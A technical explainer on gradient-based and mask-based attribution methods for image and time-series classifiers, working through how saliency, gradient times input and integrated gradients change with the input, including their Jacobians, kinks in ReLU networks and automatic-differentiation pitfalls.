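# Attribution methods as functions of the input: non-linearity, gradients and hard masks

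## What is an attribution map, and what is its gradient?

Attribution methods explain the output of a trained machine learning model. A classifier F turns an input x into a score for some class, such as a photograph into a score for "elephant" or a heart trace into a score for "abnormal". An attribution method, or explainer, takes the same model and input and returns one number per input coordinate, which is that coordinate's share in the score. This list of numbers is the attribution map, A(x). For a photograph, it has one entry per pixel, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the picture.

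For a time series, only the grid differs. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) represents a series as a table of T time steps by D features, or channels, with one value per cell. A recording with 100 time steps and 3 channels has 300 coordinates, so its attribution map has 300 scores.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines a baseline attribution method as any function that takes an input, a reference input and a model and returns one real number per coordinate. This doesn't specify how the numbers are computed, and the paper notes that many such functions don't track any real contribution. But the definition does treat the input x as a variable, so when x changes, the map changes too, at a rate that calculus can measure.

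### Saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant and the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so the paper replaces the network near the given image with its first-order Taylor expansion, the best linear approximation at that point. Its weights are the partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Saliency is the absolute value of these derivatives, and a single backward pass computes all of them. Some researchers keep the sign, which makes the mathematics easier.

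Saliency fails where the model is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so saliency gives x no credit, even though the output depends only on x.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its coordinate. For F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 at the point (1, 2), the scores are 3 and −4. In flat regions, the scores are still 0. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is slightly too strict in stating that the scores add up to the change in the output only when the model is linear. For example, max(0, x₁ − x₂) is not linear, but its scores at (3, 1) are 3 and −1, which sum to its output of 2. The scores also sum to the output for any network whose output doubles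 when the input doubles. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, build such networks by removing the bias term from each layer, and prove that one forward and backward pass then yields an attribution that satisfies the axioms they want.

Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by looking at the whole route to the input. It needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal: a black image, for instance, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. The score of coordinate i is

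IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the model's average slope along that line, and the factor in front multiplies it by the distance coordinate i moves. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1.

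That 1 is also the full change in the output, because IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the path. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and they advise users to check that the scores sum to approximately F(x) − F(x′) and add points if they don't.

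IG's scores for a prediction depend on the choice of baseline, as the example below shows. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) applies IG with 32 steps to forecasting models and uses each channel's average over the window as the baseline. This baseline stays close to data the model has seen.

### From the map to its gradient

The attribution gradient measures how the explanation changes when the input changes, whereas the model's gradient measures how the output changes. Each score Aᵢ(x) has its own gradient, found by differentiating it with respect to every input coordinate. Stacking these gradients, one row per score, gives the attribution Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the score of coordinate i changes as coordinate j changes. For a series with 300 coordinates, the model gradient has 300 entries and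 the attribution Jacobian has 90,000.

Sarpong and Commey use the product F = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as their running example, and it is simple enough to differentiate by hand.

| Explainer | Map as a function of the input | Scores at (1, 1) | Gradient of the first score at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, with sign | (x₂, x₁) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (x₁x₂, x₁x₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
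| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (x₁x₂/2, x₁x₂/2) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| IG, baseline (1, 0) | ((x₁ − 1)x₂/2, (x₁ + 1)x₂/2) | (0, 1) | (½, 0) |

In the last row, the baseline is (1, 0), so the first coordinate equals its baseline value and its score is 0. The gradient of that score is not 0, so a small change in the input can give the coordinate a nonzero attribution.

The same input change can also have a small effect under the model's gradient and a large effect under the attribution map's gradient. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) changes the output only from 1 to 0.99, because the two coordinate changes have equal and opposite effects under the model's gradient. Saliency goes from (1, 1), which ranks the coordinates equally, to (0.9, 1.1), which ranks the second first. IG with the zero baseline barely moves, from 0.5 to 0.495 on both coordinates, so the change in the map depends as much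 on the explainer as on the model here.

With a fixed baseline, IG satisfies completeness: its scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′). Each column of the IG Jacobian therefore sums to the model's derivative in that coordinate. In the third row of the table, the derivatives of the two scores with respect to x₁ are each ½, and they sum to 1, which is ∂F/∂x₁ at that point. Completeness fixes only the column's sum, so individual entries can be large and of opposite sign.

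### Linear maps, curvature and kinks

A map is linear if scaling and adding inputs scales and adds its outputs in the same way, as 3x does. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, such as 3x + 2. Anything else, x² for example, is non-linear. The derivative of an affine map is the same everywhere, while the derivative of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. (Sundararajan and colleagues list an axiom called Linearity, but it concerns a different variable: mix two models in fixed proportions and the attributions mix in the same proportions.)

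For the affine model 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, signed saliency is (3, −2) at every input, so its attribution gradient is zero. IG with a zero baseline gives (3x₁, −2x₂). The Jacobian of this IG map has 3 and −2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each score changes only with its own coordinate.

Anything beyond that comes from curvature, which the Hessian measures. The Hessian is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, and it is also the Jacobian of signed saliency. Its entry for coordinates i and j is the rate at which the slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. For the product x₁x₂, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it.

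This table looks odd for the units that make up many networks. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), has slope 0 for negative z and slope 1 for positive z, so its second derivative is zero except at z = 0, where it does not exist. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth approximation to ReLU. At z = 0 its value is about 0.69, its slope is ½ and its second derivative is ¼. A sharper version, log(1 + e^(10z))/10, is much closer to ReLU, with a value of about 0.07 at z = 0, but its second derivative there is 2.5 because the slope rises from 0 to 1 over a narrower range of z.

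### Soft masks and hard masks

Many explainers for time series do not use the model's gradient as the score. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), the field is now dominated by masking methods, which hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes. One of them, Dynamask, learns the mask and penalises abrupt jumps in the mask between neighbouring time steps.

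A mask holds one number zᵢ between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and blends the input x with a reference x′, so the model receives zᵢxᵢ + (1 − zᵢ)x′ᵢ. With a reference of zeros, the soft mask (1, 0.5) turns the input (4, 6) into (4, 3). A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, and the hard mask (1, 0) turns the same input into (4, 0). *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* uses soft values so that the mask can be optimised with gradients, although a hard mask would be the more natural choice because a coordinate either belongs to the explanation or does not.

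A hard mask's derivative is either zero or undefined. Suppose a mask keeps a coordinate when some internal score exceeds 0.5. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the mask entry at 0, so its derivative there is zero. At the threshold the entry jumps and has no derivative. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* uses a forecasting model with gates of this kind, and computes its gradient-based explanations on a softened copy of the model because gradients do not pass through the hard gates. The usual workaround in training is the straight-through estimator, which applies the hard mask in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth function, not of the mask itself, in the backward pass.

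### Budgets and sign steps

Anyone who tests how much an explanation can change has to specify how much the input may change. A common choice is a per-coordinate perturbation budget ε, the most that any entry of the input may change. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to 0.1 of the range of each series. If a series runs from −1 to 3, each value may change by up to 0.4.

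The dense sign step is the simplest way to use the whole budget. It moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its entry in g, the gradient of a loss such as the classifier's loss on an attacker's target label. With g = (0.3, −0.002, 5) and ε = 0.1, the step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), so the nearly irrelevant second coordinate moves as far as the third. With the same ε, 300 coordinates that each have a slope of 0.01 together lower the loss by about 0.3, although each contributes only about 0.001.

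To first order, the same step changes the score Aᵢ by −ε times the sum of the entries of its attribution gradient, each multiplied by the sign of the matching entry of g. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), an attacker can push the output down by lowering both inputs by 0.1. The formula predicts that each IG score falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The true value is 0.405, and the difference of 0.005 comes from curvature. If the two entries of g had opposite signs, the two terms in the sum would cancel and the formula would predict no change, even though the attribution gradient is not zero.

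### Why differentiate an attribution?

Users' oldest worry is that a score per coordinate doesn't show how coordinates interact. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) treats an interaction as the explanation of one feature's importance in terms of another. Its method, Integrated Hessians, in effect applies IG to an IG score. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each coordinate's score of ½ splits into ¼ from itself and ¼ from the other, and the four quarters sum to the output. The method needs second derivatives, so the paper replaces ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation.

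Developers also want to shape explanations during training. Hesse and colleagues work on attribution priors, which are training penalties for relying on unwanted features. The optimiser differentiates the attribution with respect to the network's weights, with the input held fixed. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) aims to keep explanations stable when the input changes. A gradient changes faster along lines of higher curvature. In networks trained with the paper's methods, explanations from before and after a small perturbation correlated significantly better.

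Attackers use the attribution gradient to find small changes to an input that alter its explanation but not its prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two similar images with the same predicted label can receive very different explanations, and that the direction that most changes the explanation can be orthogonal to the one that most changes the prediction. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues also chose what the new explanation would be. Their barely visible changes to a picture kept the network's output about constant but made the heatmap spell out "this explanation was manipulated".

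Wang and colleagues study time series, with an attacker who wants both a wrong label and a plausible explanation. The explanation sits in a target window, a small set of time steps and channels. If the window covers 10 steps of one channel in the 300-coordinate recording, the other 290 coordinates are off-window. To support an assumption behind their theorem on dense sign steps, they claim that the attributions from standard time series explainers are complex, non-linear functions of the input, and that their gradients are non-vanishing for most off-window coordinates unless the explainer uses a hard mask there. They cite the two papers on image attacks just described for the gradient claim. That claim doesn't follow from non-linearity alone, since max(0, z) is non-linear and has zero slope for every negative z.

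## Why is integrated gradients non-linear in the input?

IG satisfies the Linearity axiom, so it can sound contradictory to call IG non-linear. But the axiom is about changes to the model, at a fixed input. Lundstrom and colleagues state it as

A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G)

for any two models F and G and any numbers a and b. The input x and the baseline x′ are the same in all three terms. The axiom places no restriction on what happens when x moves.

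Integrated gradients (IG) is linear in the model but not in the input, as the product F = x₁x₂ with a zero baseline shows. At (2, 3), IG gives scores of (3, 3). Doubling the model to 2x₁x₂ doubles the scores to (6, 6), as Linearity requires, but doubling the input to (4, 6) instead quadruples the original scores to (12, 12).

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) represents the scores for this model as areas. The first score is the area under the path from baseline to input, and the second is the area above it. For the input (2, 3), the path is the diagonal of a 2-by-3 rectangle, which divides the area of 6 equally, so each score is 3. Doubling the input doubles both sides of the rectangle, which quadruples its area and therefore both scores.

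*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) studies how attribution methods act on monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁²x₂. With a zero baseline, IG splits a monomial's value in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of x₁²x₂ and x₂ gets one third. At (2, 3) the output is 12 and the scores are 8 and 4. Doubling the input multiplies both scores by eight, because the monomial has degree three. By the Linearity axiom, which concerns models rather than inputs, the IG scores for any polynomial are the sums of the scores for its monomials, so the axiom helps in working out how non-linear IG is in the input.

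### Only an affine model gives an affine map

Completeness settles the general case, because it ties the scores to F(x) at every x.

If the baseline x′ is fixed and every IG score is affine in x, then the sum of the scores is also affine in x. By completeness, this sum equals F(x) − F(x′). Since F(x′) is constant, F must be affine.

Conversely, if F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the slope in xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere on the path, so IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is affine in x.

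IG is therefore affine in the input exactly when the model is. For any other model, at least one score is non-linear, but some scores may still be linear. For example, with F = x₁ + x₂² and a zero baseline, the scores are x₁ and x₂².

Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues claim it for any model that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas give a counterexample. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would give a score of 0 for a change of 1 in the output.

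The second condition can fail for ordinary models. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no partial derivatives where x₁ = x₂, and the entire path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on that line. The proof still holds because such inputs are rare and F is continuous. If F matches an affine function at almost every input, it matches that function everywhere.

### The Jacobian of integrated gradients

Each IG score is a product of two factors, the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the average slope along the path, and both can change with x. The product rule gives

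∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ = [i = j] × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα

where [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise, and the derivatives of F are those at the path point x′ + α(x − x′). *Explaining Explanations* derives both cases in its appendix. The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which is safe if the model has continuous first and second derivatives. Networks built from sigmoid, softplus or GELU units do, while ReLU networks don't, and for them the second term needs separate treatment.

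The first term comes from the distance between xᵢ and its baseline value. Increasing xᵢ by a small amount h increases this distance by h, which contributes h times the average slope to the attribution. Changing another coordinate doesn't affect this distance, so the term appears only on the diagonal.

The second term arises because the path moves when the input moves. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) state in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that when the input changes by η, the path point at α changes by αη, so the baseline end stays fixed and the input end moves the full distance. This is why the integral contains the factor α, which gives curvature near the input almost full weight and curvature near the baseline little weight. The slope in xᵢ is different at the shifted points, and IG multiplies the average difference by the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

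Summing column j of the Jacobian provides a check. The terms under the integral add up to ∂F/∂xⱼ plus α times its rate of change along the path, which is the derivative of α·∂F/∂xⱼ with respect to α. The integral from 0 to 1 is therefore ∂F/∂xⱼ at the input, as completeness requires.

For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the first row of the Jacobian is (1.5, 1). The diagonal entry is 1.5 because the slope in x₁ at path point α is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the second derivative in x₁ alone is zero. The other entry is 1 because the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, the integral of α is ½, and the distance is 2. The second score is the same function of the input, so the second row is also (1.5, 1). The columns sum to (3, 2), the gradient of x₁x₂ at that point.

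When a feature sits at its baseline value, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the second term disappears. The feature's score is 0, and changing the other features doesn't affect it. Only the diagonal entry remains, and it equals the average slope in xᵢ along the path. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a blackbird from its black pixels. With a black baseline, these pixels all get a score of 0 whatever the rest of the picture looks like. But brightening one of them by h changes its score to approximately h times the average slope, which could be large if the network relies on that pixel.

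In practice, inputs often have many coordinates exactly at the baseline, as when a time series is padded with zeros and explained from a zero baseline. A dense sign step of size ε moves all of them off the baseline at once, and each gets a score of about ±ε times its average slope.

### Additive and quadratic models

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The slope in xᵢ depends on xᵢ alone, and IG reduces to

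IGᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

When F is a sum of single-feature functions fᵢ(xᵢ), the Jacobian of the scores is diagonal, because the mixed second derivatives of F are zero. Its diagonal entries are the slopes fᵢ′(xᵢ). Each score can still be as non-linear as its fᵢ. For F = x₁² + sin x₂ with a zero baseline, the scores are x₁² and sin x₂. At x₁ = 3, the first score is 9 and its slope is 6, of which 3 comes from the increasing distance from the baseline and 3 from the change in the average gradient along the path.

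So a non-linear attribution map doesn't imply that one feature's score depends on the other features. In this model, perturbing x₂ doesn't change the score of x₁. Conversely, if every score depends only on its own feature, completeness implies that F(x) is F(x′) plus a sum of one-feature functions. The off-diagonal entries are therefore zero at every input exactly when F is additive.

Quadratic models are the simplest ones with cross terms. Take F = ½xᵀHx, where H is a symmetric matrix and also the model's Hessian, and use a zero baseline. The slope in xᵢ at path point α is α(Hx)ᵢ, where (Hx)ᵢ is the i-th entry of the matrix H times x. Its average is half of (Hx)ᵢ, so

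IGᵢ = ½ xᵢ(Hx)ᵢ

and the entries of the Jacobian are ½[i = j](Hx)ᵢ + ½xᵢHᵢⱼ.

For example, F = x₁² + x₁x₂ has a Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0). At (2, 3), Hx is (7, 2) and the scores are 7 and 3, which sum to the output of 10. The score of x₁ contains all of x₁² and half of x₁x₂. The Jacobian of the scores has rows (5.5, 1) and (1.5, 1). Unlike a Hessian, it isn't symmetric, because the two features are at different distances from the baseline. The score of x₁ changes at rate 1 with x₂, while the score of x₂ changes at rate 1.5 with x₁.

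The quadratic case also approximates any smooth model near the baseline, because the model is close to its second-order Taylor expansion there. IGᵢ is then approximately gᵢdᵢ + ½dᵢ(Hd)ᵢ, where d = x − x′, and g and H are the model's gradient and Hessian at the baseline. Halving d halves the linear term and quarters the quadratic term, so IG becomes closer to linear as the input approaches the baseline.

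### Cross terms measure interactions

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) defines a group of features as interacting when F can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. In a smooth model, two features interact when the mixed second derivative of F with respect to them isn't zero everywhere. The off-diagonal entries of the IG Jacobian, which measure how much a change in feature j changes the credit that feature i receives, are weighted averages of these derivatives along the path. Positive and negative values can cancel along the path, so an entry that is zero at one input doesn't rule out an interaction.

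Integrated Hessians, the method of *Explaining Explanations*, turns these rates into amounts by applying IG to an IG score. The share of feature j in the score of feature i is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

for i ≠ j, with the second derivative at x′ + αβ(x − x′). This is the average of the Jacobian entry ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ along the path, multiplied by the distance that feature j moves. When i = j there is an extra term, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the double integral of ∂F/∂xᵢ at the same points. By completeness, row i of Γ sums to IGᵢ, and all the entries together sum to F(x) − F(x′).

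An exclusive-or (XOR) model has a high output when exactly one of two features is on. *Explaining Explanations* reports that such a network receives identical IG maps at (0, 0) and (1, 1), although both features are off in the first case and cancel each other in the second. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ agrees with XOR at the four corners. Its IG score for x₁ is x₁ − x₁x₂, which is 0 at both points. The gradient of that score is (1, 0) at (0, 0) and (0, −1) at (1, 1), so the Jacobian of the IG map distinguishes the two inputs, although the map itself does not. Integrated Hessians also distinguishes them, because at (1, 1) it splits the score of 0 into ½ from x₁ itself and −½ from its interaction with x₂.

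The same dependence appears in a model trained on the paper's drug data. The model predicts how leukaemia cells from patients respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements, and its most important feature is the presence of Venetoclax. The IG score for Venetoclax varies between samples that contain it, whereas an additive model would give them all the same score. Integrated Hessians attributes part of the variation to the partner drug. It finds a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which external data confirm.

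It's less clear that the diagonal entries are "main effects", as the paper calls them. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), each of the four entries of Γ is 1.5, so half of the output counts as main effects. But neither feature has any effect alone, since the product is zero whenever the other feature is at its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that a function of pure interaction between two features should have no main effects, and by this standard Integrated Hessians is wrong even for this simple product. The off-diagonal entries are still evidence that an interaction exists, though their size depends on a convention about how to divide it.

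### When is the Jacobian close to zero?

Saturation seems the most likely reason for a small attribution gradient in a smooth model. Once the output levels off, the gradient at the input shrinks, and so does the Hessian, which is the Jacobian of signed saliency. Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian at the input to detect interacting pixels but not to score them, since it can underestimate interactions where the model is flat. In the XOR network, every data point lies in a flat region, so the Hessian misses the interaction completely and only the integral along the path detects it.

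IG's Jacobian needn't shrink in the same way. One example is F = tanh(x₁ + x₂) with a zero baseline, where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At (3, 3), the output is 0.99999, each slope is about 0.00002 and each entry of the Hessian is about −0.00005. IG divides the output between the features in proportion to x₁ and x₂, so both scores are about 0.5. Raising x₂ to 4 barely changes the output, but it lowers the first score to 0.43 and raises the second to 0.57. At (3, 3), IG's Jacobian has entries of about 0.083 on the diagonal and −0.083 off it, over a thousand times larger than those of the Hessian. Each column sums to nearly zero because the output is saturated, but IG still moves credit from one feature to the other.

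The entries do fall as the input moves further out on the plateau, to about 0.008 at (30, 30). They also become tiny if the baseline is on the plateau, say at (3, 3) with the input at (4, 4), because the whole path is then flat. In that case there is almost nothing to attribute, and the scores are also close to zero.

*IG2* (2024) defines the saturated part of a path as the stretch where the output hardly changes with α. In a deep network, individual slopes can still be large there. The output's rate of change along the path is a sum of slopes, each multiplied by the distance its coordinate moves, and large slopes with opposite signs can cancel in that sum. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) computes IG separately over the saturated and unsaturated parts of the path for Inception-v3, an image classifier. The two maps have low cosine similarity, and the full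 IG map is closer to the saturated one, so the slopes on the saturated part do not all vanish.

Direct measurements also suggest that the Jacobian of a trained network isn't close to zero. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) computes it for small colour images with 3,072 coordinates, replacing ReLU with softplus. For a network trained to keep its attributions stable, the paper's figures imply an average largest singular value of about 1.7. This value is the most the Jacobian can stretch a small change in the input, so in the worst direction the attribution map changes more than the image does.

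### Small is not the same as zero

Networks of softplus or tanh units are real analytic, meaning a power series describes them around every point. Their IG scores and the derivatives of those scores are analytic too. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so an entry of the IG Jacobian is either zero at every input, as in an additive model, or nonzero at almost every input.

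For such models, Wang and colleagues' assumption that attribution gradients are non-vanishing on most off-window coordinates is therefore easy to satisfy. But it barely constrains the size of those gradients. With ε = 0.1, a Jacobian entry of 0.083 moves a score by about 0.008, and one of 0.00005 moves it by 0.000005. Showing that an attack visibly changes an explanation requires a lower bound on these entries, or at least on their sum with the right signs. Small entries can add up over a dense sign step, as small slopes do.

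Exact zeros also occur more often than "almost every input" suggests. The inputs where a feature equals its baseline value have measure zero, but padded series routinely contain such features. Rounding also produces exact zeros. The slope of tanh at 10 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, but in 32-bit arithmetic tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² returns 0.

An attribution score can change over a finite step even if its gradient is exactly zero at the starting input. In the additive model F = cos x₁ + x₂ with a zero baseline, the gradient of the score for x₁ is zero at x₁ = 0. Moving x₁ to 0.1 still changes that score by −0.005, because the gradient is nonzero over the rest of the step.

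## What happens to an attribution's gradient in a ReLU network?

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. As long as none of its units switches between slope 0 and slope 1, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) describes the input space as divided into finitely many convex polytopes, with one affine function on each. For example, F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two pieces. The output is 0 where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 where it is above.

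The gradient is constant inside each linear piece of the network, so every second derivative there is zero. At the border between two pieces, the gradient jumps and has no derivative. These borders have measure zero, so the Hessian is zero at almost every input. The effect on the attribution's gradient depends on the explainer.

### Saliency and gradient times input

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), signed saliency is (1, 1) when x₁ + x₂ > 1 and (0, 0) when x₁ + x₂ < 1. Moving the input from (0.51, 0.51) to (0.49, 0.49) lowers the output by only 0.02 but changes the saliency from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The saliency's gradient is zero on both sides of the boundary, so it can't be used to predict this jump.

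Even without a hard mask, saliency on a ReLU network is therefore an exception to Wang and colleagues' claim that attribution gradients don't vanish. This doesn't make saliency hard to change, because it changes in jumps that a first-order argument can't account for.

A ReLU network's slopes are constant inside each linear piece, so the Jacobian of the gradient times input scores has those slopes on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At (1, 1), the scores are (1, 1) and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The scores sum to 2 although the output is 1, because the method leaves out the constant −1. At a kink, each score jumps by xᵢ times the jump in its slope.

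The second derivatives also depend on which output is being explained. Classifiers usually end with a softmax, a smooth function that turns the raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. Torop and colleagues point out that softmax probabilities can have nonzero second derivatives even when those of the logits are zero. With two classes and a probability p, each entry of the Hessian inside a piece is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) times the product of the logit difference's slopes with respect to two inputs. The factor p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) is 0 at p = 0.5, −0.072 at p = 0.9 and about −0.001 at p = 0.999. This curvature comes entirely from the softmax, not the kinks, so it carries no information about what lies beyond the current piece.

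### The exact Jacobian of integrated gradients

In a ReLU network, IG can behave differently from gradient times input because its path can cross a kink, and the crossing point moves when the input moves. This can happen even though the second term of IG's Jacobian contains only second derivatives, which are zero away from kinks.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with a zero baseline, the path point αx reaches the kink when α = 1/(x₁ + x₂). Before that the slope is 0, and after it the slope is 1. For inputs above the kink, the average slope is therefore 1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂), and

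IGᵢ = xᵢ(1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂))

At (1, 1) the path crosses the kink halfway, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). The derivative of the first score is 1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂) + x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² with respect to x₁ and x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² with respect to x₂, so the first row of the Jacobian is (0.75, 0.25). The second row is (0.25, 0.75). Each column sums to 1, the model's slope in the corresponding input, as completeness requires.

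The 0.25 off the diagonal comes entirely from the kink. Raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 moves the crossing from α = 0.5 to about 0.476, so a slightly longer part of the path has slope 1, and x₁ gains about 0.024 although x₁ itself hasn't changed. For a single ReLU unit with weights wᵢ, a crossing at α* adds

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢwⱼ × α* / |Δz|

to the Jacobian entry in row i and column j, where Δz is the change in the unit's input z between the baseline and x. In the example, z goes from −1 to 1, so the term is 1 × 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. In a deeper network, each kink that the path crosses adds a similar term, with local slopes in place of the weights and the local rate of change of z in place of Δz.

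### What automatic differentiation returns

Software approximates the exact formula. *Explaining Explanations* gives the usual approximation, which averages the slopes at k fixed fractions of the path (1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1). With k = 50 and the input (1, 1), 25 of the points lie beyond the kink, so the average slope is 0.5 and the scores are right.

Automatic differentiation, the procedure frameworks use to compute derivatives, gives the wrong gradient for this sum. It treats each slope, which is either 0 or 1, as a constant, so only the factor xᵢ in front contributes, and the first row comes out as (0.5, 0).

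| Explainer on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | Scores | Exact first row of the Jacobian | First row from automatic differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, with sign | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) |

The software differentiates the sum correctly, but the sum is a step function. As x₂ rises from 1, the score of x₁ stays constant until another path point crosses the kink, and then it jumps by 1/50. The jumps are about 0.08 apart, so the score rises by about 0.24 per unit on average, close to the true 0.25, but its derivative between jumps is 0. Using 5,000 points makes the steps smaller and the scores more accurate, but the derivative between jumps is still 0, so the computed gradient doesn't improve.

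Using the computed Jacobian instead of the exact one can give a wrong prediction of a perturbation's effect. For example, lowering both inputs by 0.1 takes the first score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. The exact Jacobian predicts this change, but the computed one predicts −0.05.

Completeness provides a test that takes little computation, since each column of the Jacobian should sum to the model's slope for that input. At (1, 1) the model's slopes are 1, but the columns of the computed Jacobian sum to 0.5. The missing 0.5 is the kink's contribution. Another remedy is to change the input by a small, finite amount, recompute the scores, and divide the difference by the size of the change. This works if the change is much longer than one stair.

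The computed Jacobian of IG is exact for a ReLU network without biases when the baseline is zero. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, note that in such a network, the points on the ray from zero to x lie on the same linear piece as x. The path therefore crosses no kink, so IG equals gradient times input and its Jacobian is diagonal at almost every input. Small changes in one coordinate then don't affect the IG score of any other coordinate, even if the network is strongly non-linear.

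### When the scores jump

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a network of this kind, and its kink is the line x₁ = x₂. With a zero baseline, the scores are (x₁, −x₂) when x₁ is larger and (0, 0) when x₂ is larger. Moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) changes the output only from 0.01 to 0, but it changes the scores from (1, −0.99) to (0, 0). The scores jump near (1, 1) even though the output is continuous there. The jump is compatible with completeness because the two scores nearly cancel near the line, so their sum stays continuous.

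The jump follows from the formula for a crossing, which divides by |Δz|, the change in the unit's input along the path. On the line x₁ = x₂, that change is zero because the whole path lies in the kink. If the path nearly lies in the kink, the Jacobian exists but is large. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.01) at (1, 0.98), where the output is 0.01 and the path again crosses the kink halfway. Here Δz is 0.02, and the first row of the exact Jacobian is (25.5, −25), but automatic differentiation still returns (0.5, 0).

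Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, makes exact jumps easy to produce. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a constant baseline gives neighbouring positions the same activation, except near the edges. If two of them also tie for the maximum at the input, in the first layer they tie along the whole path from baseline to input, which therefore lies in a kink. A tiny change that breaks the tie one way or the other can move the credit from one part of a series to another.

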